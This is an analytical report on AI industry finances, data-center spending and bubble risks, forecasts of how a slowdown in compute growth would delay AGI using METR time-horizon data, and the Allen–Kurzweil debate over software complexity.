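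Anthropic's $567 million operating loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* attributes $72.4 billion of that to an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the increase in their value as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

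OpenAI is using up its money much faster. If its operating losses stayed at $10.9 billion a quarter, they would total $131 billion in three years, about as much as it now holds. Operating losses are only a rough guide to cash spending, since they can include non-cash costs such as shares given to employees. But OpenAI's compute contracts will require larger payments later.

If OpenAI's $750 billion all falls due between 2027 and 2030, its revenue would have to grow about 60% a year from $50 billion for the four-year total to match the compute bill. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. By the same method, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow only about 21% a year.

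Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can spend all its revenue on compute. In the first half of 2026, compute took 55% of Anthropic's revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. To keep compute at 55% of revenue through 2030, Anthropic would have to grow its revenue about 50% a year, and OpenAI would have to nearly double its revenue every year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's also grew by nearly half in that quarter, before it stalled.

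### Where the loop can break

Demand is the most obvious weak point, because developers commit to compute years ahead without similar commitments from most of their customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave at short notice. By June, customers had promised the company only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

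Anthropic's own contracts with its suppliers are much stricter. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement. However, it can end its SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from March 2027. Of the $895.4 billion in commitments across all suppliers, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

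Falling prices could reduce profit margins even if demand holds up. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing a fixed amount of text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026. A seller now must process 34 times as much text to earn the same revenue. Prices fell partly because of competition from open models, which anyone can download and run. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers evidently pay extra for better models. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even another 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage keeps growing at its current pace.

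Costs can also rise if a developer misjudges how much compute it will need. When demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A developer that books too much pays for idle chips.

Lenders are the next weak point, since the cloud companies now rely on debt as well as profits. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, from the regional Italian outlet LaC News24, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion in 2027. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius are more exposed. Their investors already worry that higher interest rates will make new debt too expensive or that lenders will pull out.

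Some suppliers guarantee their customers' debts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the equipment would be sold, and if the sale raised less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would pay the difference.

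If $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion, the guarantee raises the lenders' recovery to $29 billion. Broadcom pays the $14 billion difference, and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion in total. It would probably have to pay when its own chip sales were falling, since the same slump would hurt both companies.

Investors can lose confidence even when the technology hasn't changed. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on the first trading day after it published its third-quarter results, despite healthy profits. News of OpenAI's flat revenue contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei fell 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. OpenAI had already settled for a smaller funding round than planned, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, lower than the one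 it first sought.

Investors are still putting money into AI, however. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares on November 19 in the largest initial public offering ever, despite widespread talk of an AI bubble. The shares later fell below their offer price, but by early December they had recovered to 45% above it.

### Spending on the present trend

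By a Financial Times count earlier in the year, the four largest buyers planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025. If that growth rate continued for four more years, their spending in 2030 would be:

$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion

The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows 5% a year in dollar terms, it will produce about $146 trillion in 2030. These four companies would be investing nearly 5% of that, up from 0.6% in 2026.

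They could not pay for this out of their existing businesses. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, leaving them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion. That implies they would bring in about $1 trillion before the investment. The table assumes this income grows 20% a year, close to the recent revenue growth of the biggest US technology companies. The comparison is rough because the bank's group may not be the same four companies.

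| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Cash from operations | Shortfall | Spending as share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion | 4.9% |

The trend could well last another year. In August, Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, predicted that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, almost exactly what the four would spend at 77% growth. To keep the trend going after that, the companies would have to borrow or raise far more than they have needed to so far.

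If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, the companies would have to write off about $3.1 trillion in 2030, a fifth of the $15.4 trillion in spending from 2026 to 2030. If that took half of the revenue from the new equipment, leaving the rest for electricity, staff, interest and profit, the equipment would have to bring in $6.2 trillion that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn a little under $120 billion a year. Cloud and advertising businesses also earn money from AI, but $6.2 trillion is 2.4 times the total current revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX.

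AI could plausibly bring in that much only by replacing a lot of paid work. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or about $73 trillion in 2030 on these assumptions, so the $6.2 trillion would equal 8.5% of all earnings. An AI that could do most office work might be worth that much to employers. Spending could stay on its trend through 2030 if something close to AGI arrived by then and businesses adopted it quickly. If AI remained only a very useful tool, investors would probably stop paying well before 2030.

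Spending can keep rising even if its growth slows a great deal. If it grew 25% a year, the four companies would spend about $1.8 trillion in 2030, or 1.2% of world output. But Oracle, a large buyer, expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, when it wants to finance growth without outside money, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

### The bubble argument

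People who think AI is a bubble point first to the businesses that buy it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If customers buy AI because their competitors do, and it doesn't make them more profitable, they will eventually cut their budgets, and many can do so at short notice.

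Circular financing may hide the weakness until then. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia. Anthropic can spend that money on cloud services, the cloud companies buy Nvidia chips, and Nvidia reports higher sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI proved less profitable than expected, share prices would fall just as debts became harder to repay and promised revenue failed to arrive.

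The assets would also lose value quickly. The railroads and fiber-optic cables left over from earlier booms stayed useful for decades, so an owner could wait ten years for demand to catch up. A company that buys chips cannot wait that long, because better ones come out within a few years. About 75% of Microsoft's latest capital expenditure went to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. If the equipment in the 2030 example lasted three years instead of five, the annual write-off would rise from $3.1 trillion to $4.5 trillion.

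The best reply is that paying customers have so far arrived faster than almost anyone expected. Benjamin Todd points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all leading developers by the end of the year, published before the news of OpenAI's flat autumn, now looks much too high, but the two companies still beat the superforecasters' figure five months early.

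Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter came from its customers, not from circular financing. More than 11,900 of those customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. When Google buys Anthropic's shares, Anthropic records an investment rather than a sale, though the money can inflate the sales of cloud and chip companies. The suppliers' investments are also small compared with Anthropic's obligations. Google invested $10 billion, while Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033. Customers or new investors will have to provide nearly all of that.

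The McKinsey result is harder to dismiss, but it counts how many companies report an effect, not how large the effect is. The share could stay at 37% while the gains within that group grew several times over. Companies that already used Anthropic's models a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, which suggests that at least some found the models worthwhile and that their gains were growing. But the benefit may not have grown as much as the spending, especially since managers are still experimenting and the bills are small compared with payroll.

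The short life of chips also helps their owners. If demand weakens, a company can stop buying, and within a few years most of the old equipment is off its books. A chip that is no longer the best can still run cheaper models as long as the revenue covers its electricity.

The evidence therefore casts more doubt on whether revenue can keep growing fast enough than on whether demand is real. Customers pay for AI, and in the summer of 2026 they wanted more of it than Anthropic could supply. But OpenAI and others have signed contracts that make sense only if revenue keeps growing at rates that few large companies have ever sustained, so there could still be a bubble despite the real demand.

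### What a crash would leave standing

When the dot-com bubble burst, the Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies went bankrupt. But people kept going online, engineers kept improving the technology, and Amazon survived a fall of over 90% in its share price. A similar crash in AI shares would hurt investors and slow the construction of data centers, but research would continue as long as somebody could pay for it.

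If the four largest buyers cut their 2026 spending in half, they would still spend about $365 billion a year. By Fitzgerald's figures, they spent about $250 billion in 2024, when many observers already thought the sums excessive. These companies also have large profits from advertising, shopping and software. The AI laboratories of the 1970s depended on a handful of government agencies, so one review could end most of the funding in a country. For funding to collapse like that today, several rich companies would have to lose interest at once.

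The independent developers are more fragile. Anthropic received about $105 billion from its share sales and already held $132 billion, giving it about $237 billion in total. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from September 2026. OpenAI has about $130 billion and much larger losses, and it will not list publicly until 2027 at the earliest. If investors refused to provide more money, OpenAI would have to renegotiate its contracts, cut its research or find a buyer.

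Developers cannot easily save money by training fewer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that stopped releasing new ones would soon lose customers to its rivals. In a general crash, developers might all slow down, which would ease the pressure to release new models. They might also choose to spend scarce money on small experiments to improve algorithms rather than on one enormous training run.

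If a developer went bankrupt, the chips it had rented would still be in the data centers. The cloud companies would look for new customers and probably have to cut their prices, so universities, startups and surviving rivals could rent compute they cannot afford today. That supply would shrink as the chips aged, unless somebody bought new ones.

A true AI winter would probably also require the technology to disappoint. If new models stopped improving, or customers found they could not trust them with important work, the profitable companies would lose their reason to keep spending, as the agencies did after the ALPAC report. OpenAI's sales after GPT-6.2 show how quickly one weak model can affect revenue, but one poor release does not mean that the underlying method has stopped working.

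## How much a slowdown in computing power would delay AGI

Shortages of power, chips or money would probably slow the growth of compute without stopping it. How much this would delay AGI depends on how closely AI progress follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast.

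### Measured time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave these estimates:

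| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent time-horizon values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight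 hours or more, and METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

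Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. With the larger task set, METR found 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The blogger ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error that size would shift a forecast by about five months.

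Horizons also look much shorter on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company figures to estimate the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time, and gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If real-work horizons doubled every four months, they would reach that length in about 20 months, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

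### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first connects effective compute to the time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is the compute used for training in FLOP, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The only assumption about F is that it is smooth.

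The second equation, a standard one in the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, with time t in years, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. Each time A doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β unless researchers run more experiments to make up for it. Over time, the growth of algorithms therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experiments:

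growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

On a logarithmic scale, half of 4x growth a year is 2x a year, because two years at 2x give the same increase as one year at 4x.

The first equation implies that the horizon grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A). The number γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, C + E, the equations combine into one:

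growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. With λ and β fixed, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Slower compute growth therefore delays AGI in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and researchers can run fewer experiments to find better algorithms. So flat spending would cause a much longer delay than we would expect if hardware, spending and algorithms were independent. On Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, flat spending would cut compute growth from 3.75x to 1.5x a year, which is 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms slowed in the same proportion, effective compute would grow about 2.1x a year. A thousandfold increase would then take 9.3 years, about six and a half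 years longer than if the full trend continued. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year and the delay would be only 1.7 years.

These figures somewhat overstate the harm in the first years. Algorithmic progress would not slow as soon as spending stopped growing, because researchers would still be working through results from earlier experiments. Whitfill and colleagues think the adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly and somewhat longer when it isn't.

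### Testing the relationship

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

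They had 30 data points, each a model's result on one set of tests. They let each combination of model family and test have its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all the points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the R-squared), though the points leveled off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the R-squared to 94.9%.

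The fitted value of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With compute growing 4x a year, these two numbers give a horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The agreement is encouraging because neither number was chosen to fit METR's trend.

But the test covers only two model families and a range of about 10,000-fold in compute. Whitfill and colleagues also inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They did run Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the results decisive.

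The leveling off makes the forecast delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 0.972. Each doubling of the horizon then requires more compute than the last, so a slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. If GPT-6 Astra really can do such tasks, this version has already proved too pessimistic.

### The length of the delay

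Going from a 16-hour horizon to a work-month, about 167 hours, requires a 10.4-fold increase (167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long this takes at two doubling times. Its last column uses the fall in compute growth that *Slowdown After 2028* projects if training budgets stop rising.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Compute growth halves | Compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year |
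|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months | 89 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months | 51 months |

A slowdown of a given size multiplies the remaining time by the same factor in both rows. Faster progress beforehand shortens the delay in months and also leaves fewer doublings to go when the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI. They estimated the company's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch's data, and took its future spending from internal projections that The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue afterward, and that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

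In this forecast, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability are always shorter than those it can complete with 50% reliability, so more of the progress toward month-long tasks has to happen after growth in compute has slowed. Harder milestones have longer delays for the same reason.

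Progress since then has been faster than the seven-month trend behind these dates. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon when OpenAI released it in September 2026, a month-long horizon is about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown could come earlier, though, because OpenAI's revenue stalled in autumn 2026, after the projections were made.

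A slowdown could still delay horizons closer to what AGI might require. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Claude Mythos Preview was at about four hours in early 2026, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, which leaves nine doublings. At four months each, they would take three years, until early 2029. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, six doublings would already have happened, and the last three would take two years instead of one. Halving compute growth from early 2026 would cause a three-year delay.

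### Whether compute or researchers set the pace

All of these delays depend on the second equation's assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. Because the equation leaves out researchers, it also rules out a software intelligence explosion.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model. The growth of algorithms then becomes:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

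L is the amount of research labor, and α (alpha) is its weight relative to experiments. Using an estimate for OpenAI of α = 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6x a year, halving compute growth in this model would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers barely soften the effect, even with twice the weight of experiments, because companies add staff much more slowly than chips. A company that runs short of money for chips would probably hire fewer people too.

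A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a rough check on α. It asked OpenAI researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. If either loss would reduce output equally, α is about 0.4, which gives compute more weight than the appendix does and brings the result closer to exact proportionality. Answers about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that the appendix gives researchers too little weight.

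AI could change the calculation if it does research work, because the supply of labor would no longer depend on hiring. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, the appendix formula implies that research labor would have to grow about 6.7x a year, instead of 1.6x, to keep the horizon growing at its old rate. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems might provide that much extra labor. However, the formula assumes that labor can replace experiments without limit. If researchers need results from large training runs before they can choose what to try next, extra workers will mostly wait for chips.

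The recent acceleration in time horizons is hard to explain with compute alone. If horizons now double every three to four months instead of every seven, the formula implies that compute growth has risen from 4x to about 16x a year. Epoch's figures for training compute show no comparable increase.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence that AI labor matters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main finding, that Anthropic's score on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using AI in its own research.

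Outsiders cannot check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute also does not show how much the compute for experiments grew. Still, if METR is even half right, the compute-only model overstates how much a slowdown in computing power would delay AGI.

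### Why the yearly odds might fall after 2030

Benjamin Todd and others argue that AGI is most likely to arrive while compute is still growing very fast. If developers haven't built it before that growth slows, around 2030, the chance of AGI in each following year will be lower. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, but the faster compute grows, the more of the possible thresholds it passes each year.

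Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, provided it hasn't arrived already. If that rate never changed, the median forecast would be 2033. But suppose compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year after 2030. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would slow to 27% of its old rate, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall to about 2.7%. The median would move to 2040, although the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would still be 34%.

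Reaching 2030 without AGI would also be evidence that the problem is harder than expected, which should lower the odds further. But the odds might hardly fall if AI were already doing much of the research by then. The question matters for many forecasts because Sarma and colleagues find that the central estimates of compute-based models fall in the 2030s, when such a slowdown would be under way.

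Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts two people whose forecasts imply very different consequences from a slowdown around 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even if his forecast is a year or two too early, a slowdown after 2028 would come too late to matter much. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher who co-founded the automation startup Mechanize, expects most of the work toward AGI to remain undone by then.

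In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. His median for a more demanding milestone, US economic growth above 5% a year, was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil sees no existing trend that would lead to full automation within two or three years, and warns against extending a trend without a theory of why it should continue. He also expects AI agents to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do effortlessly are often the hardest for machines. He disagrees most with people who expect AGI soon about a software intelligence explosion, which he doubts will happen.

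If he is right about that, progress after the spending boom would depend mainly on compute, and AGI could then take decades under Whitfill and colleagues' formula. If compute grew 1.4x a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 15 months and a seven-month one to 26. If AGI still needed ten doublings at that point, they would take about 13 or 22 years, respectively.

The evidence since Erdil wrote is mixed. In a year and a half, time horizons on software tasks have grown from about two hours to perhaps a week, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests that automation of AI research has begun to matter. But METR's newest tests fit his view that some human abilities will be hard to automate. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable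 Tasks* (2026).

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress will slow even if developers can still buy more compute. Recent progress has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model may work on a problem for hours and learn only whether it succeeded, whereas text prediction gives it feedback on every token. As tasks get longer, developers must use more compute for each piece of feedback. Ord also points out that many gains came from letting models reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

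*METR time horizons now 10x year* likewise predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. When reinforcement learning is 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. When it is half the budget, the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Developers have already used up much of this cheap growth, since the stages after text prediction now take at least half of training compute.

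In one scenario in that post, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November update reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no sign of that slowdown, but a trend fitted to models from a year or more would be slow to show a change that began in the last few months.

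## Whether software complexity is a barrier

Faster chips and larger budgets lead to AGI only if developers have software that can use them. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the software would take far longer than the hardware. Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines much more intelligent than people would change the world faster than anyone could foresee.

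### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as better hardware, because running today's programs faster doesn't make them more intelligent.
2. There are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or design something equivalent from scratch.
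3. Scientists are only beginning to understand human cognition, and to finish by 2045 they would have to speed up enormously.
4. They are unlikely to speed up that much, because discoveries come irregularly and each level of understanding is more complicated than the one before.

Allen and Greaves called the last point the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories to describe it. A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors in regular rows, so an engineer who understands one understands most of the others. Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look.

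*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues that engineers can scan and simulate systems they don't understand, including the brain. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, counter that a complete anatomical diagram of a bird is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports them. Biologists published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behavior.

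For the third route, designing intelligence from scratch, they pointed to how narrow AI was in 2011. A chess program couldn't use its skill to play any other game, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the human body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Both examples are now out of date. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one learning method, though it trained a separate network for each game. Any current language model can answer the question about the tightrope walker.

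The complexity brake is also less universal than Allen and Greaves suggested. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks it also applies to cancer and macroeconomics, where researchers made a lot of progress before it set in. But a reader replied under his post that science sometimes gets simpler, as when Newton explained the motions of planets and falling objects with the same few laws. Nobody can tell in advance whether intelligence will get harder to understand, as cancer did, or simpler, as gravity did.

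### Lanier and the reverse Moore's Law

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) complained that software does not improve the way hardware does. He described Moore's Law as computing getting about twice as fast for the same cost every year and a half. Software, he argued, became slower and more bloated until it used up whatever the new hardware offered.

Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. On his old laptop the job took about an hour. Ten years later, on a machine that was better in every respect, he had to let it run overnight. Part of the reason is that, for many problems, doubling the size more than doubles the work. Comparing every file with every other takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and 50 million for 10,000 files, so a computer ten times as fast would still need ten times as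 long. Different parts of a machine also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's hard disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, so the connection became a bottleneck.

Lanier's other reason was what he called brittleness. Conventional software "breaks before it bends", since one wrong character can stop a program. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to replace, and programmers under time pressure rarely plan for later programmers. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome these problems without new ideas, and in *Postscript Re*, a follow-up about Kurzweil, he denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inevitably speeding up.

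He later made this more precise in Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, where he says that Moore's Law works for things with simple interfaces to their surroundings and fails for things with complicated ones. This has held up rather well. Language models have an unusually simple interface, with text as both input and output, and have improved very quickly. Robots, which have to deal with friction, clutter and worn parts, have improved more slowly.

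### Kurzweil's reply

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil accepted that software was the more disputed part of his forecast. Allen and Greaves objected that his law of accelerating returns, under which information technology improves exponentially, was only a past trend that could end. Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that particular technologies reach their limits but the larger trend continues. For example, when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, researchers worked harder on transistors. He compared the trend to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behavior of a gas very precisely although nobody can predict the path of any one molecule.

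The comparison is weak. A gas contains vast numbers of molecules that follow the same physical laws, so their differences average out. AI research depends on far fewer people, who copy one another and may all be stuck on the same problem. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints much of the exchange, adds that Kurzweil seems to assume people will solve every future problem because they solved hard ones in the past. His long-run data also covered the price and capacity of hardware, where Allen and Greaves were willing to concede progress.

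Kurzweil's better argument tries to put a limit on the brain's complexity. If every circuit had its own design, he wrote, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the instructions for building a brain are in the genome, which is far smaller:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. He then removes repetition, since some DNA sequences occur hundreds of thousands of times. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he compresses the genome about 30 to 1 and gets 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. By 2010 he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and assigned half of it to the brain. Gizmodo reported that he equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

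The compression figure is doubtful. Most of the genome's repeated sequences have mutated and no longer match exactly, so programs designed to compress DNA usually need about 1.6 bits per base pair, or roughly 600 million bytes for a human genome. A better basis for a small number is the estimate by Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, which suggests that the rest does little that depends on its exact sequence. Eight percent of 750 million bytes is 60 million, close to Kurzweil's later figure for the whole genome.

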